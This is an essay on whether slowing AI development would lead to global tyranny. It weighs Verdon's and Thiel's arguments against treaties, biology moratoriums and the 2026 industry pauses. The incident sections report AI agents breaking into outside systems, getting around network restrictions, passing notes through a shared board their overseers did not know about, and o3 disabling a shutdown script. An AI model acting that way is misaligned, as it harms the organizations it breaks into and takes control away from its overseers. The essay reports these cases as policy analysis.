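Verdon and Hsu put together an argument of this kind at Manifest in June 2026. Hsu supplied the first two steps, and Verdon agreed and added most of the rest:

1. Controlling AI means controlling it everywhere. If every country but Singapore stops, Singapore wins.
2. Only a world government could do that. It would have to watch "every person in a basement" and ban whole branches of knowledge.
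3. So much power in one place attracts people who want it for themselves. Verdon thinks most of those who worry about AI mean well, but he doesn't trust their bosses, or whoever might push the bosses aside.
4. The new rulers keep the best AI, use it to manufacture the public's consent, and suppress the variety on which progress depends.

If this is the only way a pause could become permanent, then q, the chance that it does, is the product of the probabilities of the four steps, each assuming that the previous step has happened. If each probability is 50%, q is about 6%, and the pause is worth having only if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than six percentage points. If each is 10%, q is one in 10,000. So the argument can be decisive or almost irrelevant, depending on how likely the steps are, and the first two are much more likely for some kinds of slowdown than for others.

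The last step has its own problem, because Verdon also told Hsu that "there's always gonna be a rebellious group somewhere". If he is right, no government could hold back AI forever. He could answer that a ruler with a superhuman AI could crush any rebellion, but then the tyranny depends on the ruler having an AI that nobody else has. A ban that also bound the government would prevent that monopoly, though a government could acquire one under cover of a ban.

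A company or country could also get a monopoly by winning the race. Malo Bourgon runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence. He told Clearer Thinking that anyone who built a superintelligence and could control it would be enormously powerful. So fear of concentrated power isn't by itself a reason to go faster.

### Thiel's one-world state

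Thiel reaches a similar conclusion through the Bible. He suggested at Oxford in 2023 that people should perhaps fear a totalitarian world state "more than Armageddon", according to The New Republic's *What's Up With Peter Thiel's Obsession With the Antichrist?* He told the New York Times that one-world governance is people's default political answer to existential risks. *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*, an essay on Joe Lonsdale's blog, treats that remark as a clue to why he took up the subject.

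Thiel then gave four private lectures in San Francisco between 16 September and 6 October 2025 (Colsy, *Peter Thiel's Antichrist lectures*, 2026). They were off the record, but recordings leaked. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) quotes him as saying that the Antichrist of this century is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science" and will come to power by talking constantly about Armageddon and promising peace and safety. He called Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the climate activist Greta Thunberg "legionnaires" of the Antichrist who argue for world government to stop science.

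Thiel took the theme to Paris early in 2026, where he described a choice between a one-world state and a collapse like Armageddon if that project fails (Fortune, 2026). According to Catholic Outlook's *Peter Thiel’s antichrists, Pope Leo, and the new arms race*, he lectured in Rome from 16 to 18 March and published an essay, "The Pope and the Antichrist", on 15 July. *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) summarizes the essay, in which Thiel and his co-author Sam Wolfe picture the Antichrist as a kindly administrator. In their account, activists and AI-safety researchers unwittingly help him by building the treaties, shared regulations and AI moratoriums he will need to rule.

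The theology contains a political theory that an atheist could hold. The Catholic Herald (2026) explains that for Thiel, new technology keeps creating new centres of power, which counteracts the usual drift towards a single one. On this view, stopping technology would remove a safeguard against tyranny. The printing press gives the argument some support, since it weakened the Catholic Church's hold on Europe. But new technology has strengthened central governments too. Thiel himself complained in San Francisco about financial surveillance that makes money hard to hide, and computers have made that surveillance much easier.

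Lichtenberg objects that Thiel's Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel's businesses. That is a reason to check Thiel's argument carefully, though a convenient belief can still be true. Lichtenberg's stronger objection is that if supporters of regulation are serving the Antichrist, nobody can discuss in good faith whether a particular rule is any good.

Thiel also exaggerates what his opponents want. In 2023 Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large AI training runs, enforced if necessary by bombing a rogue data centre. That would be an extreme treaty, but he wanted existing countries to sign and enforce it. Bostrom comes closer to Thiel's description. His 2019 paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" argued that if a technology let small groups destroy civilization, preventing this might require global governance and intrusive surveillance. But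 he also discussed the dangers of such powers, and he has never wanted to stop all science.

The nuclear age offers the best test of whether fear of Armageddon leads to a world state. After Hiroshima, Albert Einstein and many others argued that only a world government could prevent a nuclear war. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority that would own or control dangerous nuclear facilities everywhere, but the Soviet Union rejected it. Although people have had good reason to fear nuclear war for eighty years, countries have remained sovereign and relied on hotlines, inspections and treaties. This is only one case, so it can't rule out a different outcome next time.

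### How much control a slowdown needs

Treaties are also relevant to Verdon's first two steps. Under a 1987 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them now. Control of nuclear weapons is far from perfect, but the arrangements behind it are even further from a world government.

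Verdon thinks AI differs from nuclear weapons because it is useful for more than destruction. He told Hsu and his colleagues that if America and China agreed to pause, both would secretly carry on because there is "too much upside". His prediction fits the history of agreements that nobody checks. For example, the Soviet Union signed a ban on biological weapons in 1972 and then ran a huge secret programme for about 20 years, because the treaty had no inspections.

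Checking would be easier for AI than for germs, at least at first. The largest training runs need tens of thousands of specialized chips and as much electricity as a city, and only a few companies can make the chips. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who expects AI to take over by default, hopes instead for international agreements enforced by hardware and democratic decisions about the values of AI systems. According to Rodriguez, who interviewed him, Kokotajlo puts the odds of that better future at 25% to 30%.

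The longer a restriction lasts, the more control it takes to enforce. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing power. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the amount needed halves about every eight months. If that continued, a system that takes 32,000 chips to train today would take 4,000 in two years and about one in ten years. A ban would probably slow this progress, since researchers find many improvements by experimenting on large machines, but it would not undo what they already know. Inspecting large data centres could be enough to enforce an agreed two-year pause, but a permanent ban might eventually have to cover people training systems at home.

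A short slowdown may not need an agreement. If the leading companies are a year ahead of everyone else, they can wait up to a year and still be in front, so Singapore matters only if it can catch up in that time. Verdon's argument is therefore much more convincing against Yudkowsky's indefinite halt than against a year's delay.

### Restraints that ended and restraints that lasted

A short delay could still turn into a long one. Germany's closure of its nuclear plants outlasted the panic that prompted it, and Bostrom has described how each new group of people might postpone superintelligence again. In biology, some restraints have ended and one has lasted.

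In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They worried, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses might escape and spread cancer. Laboratories seem to have kept to the voluntary moratorium. In February 1975, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with rules that required stronger containment for more dangerous experiments. Governments relaxed the rules over the following years as the work proved safer than many had feared. By 1978, scientists had made human insulin in bacteria.

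By contrast, nobody has yet produced a confirmed human clone, although Chinese scientists announced in 2018 that they had cloned two monkeys. Dozens of countries made it illegal to clone a person after scientists in Scotland announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. The United Nations passed only a non-binding declaration, and the United States has never had a federal ban.

Neither the restraint on human cloning nor the pause in recombinant DNA research needed a world government or stopped biology from advancing. The restraint on cloning has probably lasted because hardly anyone wants a cloned child, and the early methods were so unreliable that Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts. Recombinant DNA was extremely useful, and the people who had paused it wanted to start again. In both respects AI looks more like recombinant DNA, which suggests that a pause in AI would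 be hard to sustain. When Berg's group called for the pause, it also asked for a conference to decide what should happen next. Anyone who fears a permanent pause in AI could demand something similar, such as a pause that expires unless governments vote to renew it.

The comparison also shows where restraints are weak. In 2018 a Chinese scientist, He Jiankui, announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited, against a widely shared norm, and a Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. The norm could survive that breach because it affected only a few children. If a single hidden project could build an AI that took over the world, one breach would defeat the purpose of a ban.

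### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had entered three outside organizations' systems during badly configured tests. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had authorized the intrusions. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks and that OpenAI paused training on its latest model for just over two weeks. OpenAI began releasing that model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. After another agent got around network restrictions later that month, OpenAI announced a broader pause that would last until it was confident in its new safeguards.

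On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which asked for "an extra year or two" to make AI safe. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* describes the proposal's three stages: independent evaluators would work inside AI companies, then companies in democratic countries would coordinate, and eventually there would be some international coordination that included China. Amadori quotes a passage in which Amodei also calls for national regulation modelled on the American agency that certifies aircraft. None of this requires a world government, though the third stage would need a good deal of cooperation between rival governments.

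Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support. But according to Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?*, Altman also said that pacing does "not mean 'stopping'". Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2* records that when a reporter asked Altman about decelerating AI, he replied that he wouldn't use that word.

Verdon and Andreessen had rejected this kind of plan in advance. In June Verdon said that any pause would leak and that no regulation was best for now. According to Hays (2024), in *The CEO of Anthropic blasts VC Marc Andreessen's argument*, Andreessen had argued by 2024 that governments shouldn't regulate AI because it is "just math", and Amodei attacked that justification at a conference that November. The phrase is true of AI models in a sense, but it is also true of the software that steers a missile, so it doesn't show how much harm a model could do.

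The investor David Sacks, who was President Trump's AI adviser until March, had a better reply. He said that if the unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic were really dangerous, those companies should slow down themselves, since "You guys are the frontier", but shouldn't get special treatment from regulators in return. The investor Michael Burry called the proposal self-serving, because a slowdown helps companies that are already ahead. This is a fair suspicion about the second stage, for which Amodei wanted an exemption from competition law. It is much weaker against the pauses in August, since a company that stops alone gives its rivals time to catch up. Fortune (2026) reports that in an earlier exchange over regulation, Amodei said Anthropic tries hard to make proposals that slow down frontier companies.

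Some critics who want stronger regulation share this distrust of the companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to go public, and he doubts that the industry should police itself. Verdon would agree that a few executives shouldn't control AI, but his remedy is an unregulated market, which Karpf sees as a cause of the danger.

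The American and Chinese governments both reacted badly. Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the essay an attempt to hold China back and preserve an American monopoly, according to Alberto. A world government that stops AI looks very unlikely when the two countries that would have to found it won't even agree to slow down.

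Amodei has since become more specific. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2 December 2026) lists five principles for legislation that Amodei proposed in a sequel. They cover risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators with the same access as employees, pacing, and a speed limit meant to keep AI systems from fully taking over the work of improving themselves. A permanent speed limit would be more than a delay, but it would still allow AI to advance.

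The summer's short pauses are weak evidence against Verdon's argument. Two companies stopped some of their work and later restarted it, without global controls or a new world authority. But they stopped only for weeks, too little time for any rival to have gained much ground. A pause of a year or two would make it much harder for everyone to keep waiting.

### Breaking out without wanting to survive

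Verdon's forecast that AI won't kill everyone relies partly on his claim that current systems have little or no interest in their own survival. The Hugging Face attack doesn't refute this. METR, which evaluates AI systems, studied the attack and reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

That is less reassuring than it sounds, because it means that agents can do serious damage while pursuing an ordinary goal. A system may also protect itself in order to complete its task. In 2025 the research group Palisade found that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. Even if the model's only goal was to finish the maths, an engineer trying to switch it off would have faced the same difficulty.

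Present systems shut down after each job, but this also matters less than Verdon suggests, because a system can leave notes that let a later run continue its plan. Mowshowitz says in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that for months the models OpenAI was training had access to what was in effect a shared message board, and that OpenAI discovered this only after the attack.

Verdon has a better point about security testing. He gave Hsu the example of companies that train AI for cyberattacks and so help cause the disaster they fear. A month later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. But companies that didn't run such tests would know less about what their systems could do, and the September incident happened in a training run.

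### Many AIs or a few

Verdon's alternative to central control is to spread AI so widely that no company or government can dominate the rest. He told Hsu that Anthropic had recently lost control of its most powerful model to the American government, and that this would have mattered less if OpenAI and xAI had had equally good models. This is his account of a dispute in which he sides with the government, but his general point that central control is fragile is sound.

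The Hugging Face attack also gives him some support. According to The AI Daily Brief, an openly available Chinese model helped the company defend itself, and critics of Amodei cited this as evidence that open models help defenders. Hugging Face would have been worse off if only OpenAI had had advanced AI. But hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined the attack rather than keeping one another in check. Those agents all worked for one company in one test, and it is still unknown how independent AIs with different owners would behave.

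The physicist Michael Nielsen's worry is that technology keeps giving individuals and small groups more power to destroy. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, wonders whether someone will eventually discover a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple way for a small group to do catastrophic damage. Suppose that n people have an AI that could supply such a recipe, and each has a probability p of using it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does so is

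1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is one in 100,000, the yearly chance is 0.005% with five people, 9.5% with 10,000 people and almost 100% with a million. This doesn't depend on whether the AI has wishes of its own. Nielsen argues that an obedient superintelligence would be dangerous if a doomsday cult used it, because the basic problem is how much power it gives its users.

The formula assumes that nobody can stop the attack, but Verdon expects other people's AIs to stop it. Whether many AIs are safer than a few therefore depends on the kind of danger. Spreading AI widely helps against a tyrant, who has to overpower everyone else, but makes things worse if one reckless person can do irreversible harm before anybody reacts. Microsoft's Satya Nadella tried to address both worries in September by backing independent auditors and insisting that a handful of entities must not control AI.

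### Speeding up defence first

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed another way to deal with both dangers in his November 2023 essay "My techno-optimism". He calls this approach "d/acc", where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential. He wants people to speed up technologies that make it easier to protect than to attack, such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air and software that programmers can prove is secure. Better defences would let many people have powerful tools without any one person being able to ruin everything. He prefers this to a world authority because he distrusts concentrated power about as much as Verdon does.

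Defensive research is hard to tell from offensive research. Research on how a virus escapes immunity can help to design either a vaccine or a weapon, and a program that finds security flaws is useful both to people who want to fix them and to people who want to exploit them. Nielsen also thinks there could be recipes for ruin that no defence can stop, in which case the only protection is not to develop the science that leads to them.

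Buterin has acknowledged that defences may not be ready in time. In January 2025 he suggested that, if milder measures such as legal liability proved insufficient, governments could prepare a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Large AI machines, but not home computers, would contain a chip that needed weekly approval from three international bodies to keep running. Each approval would apply to every machine at once, so the bodies could not switch off a rival's machines while keeping their own running. The bodies would still have to be trustworthy enough to turn the machines back on.
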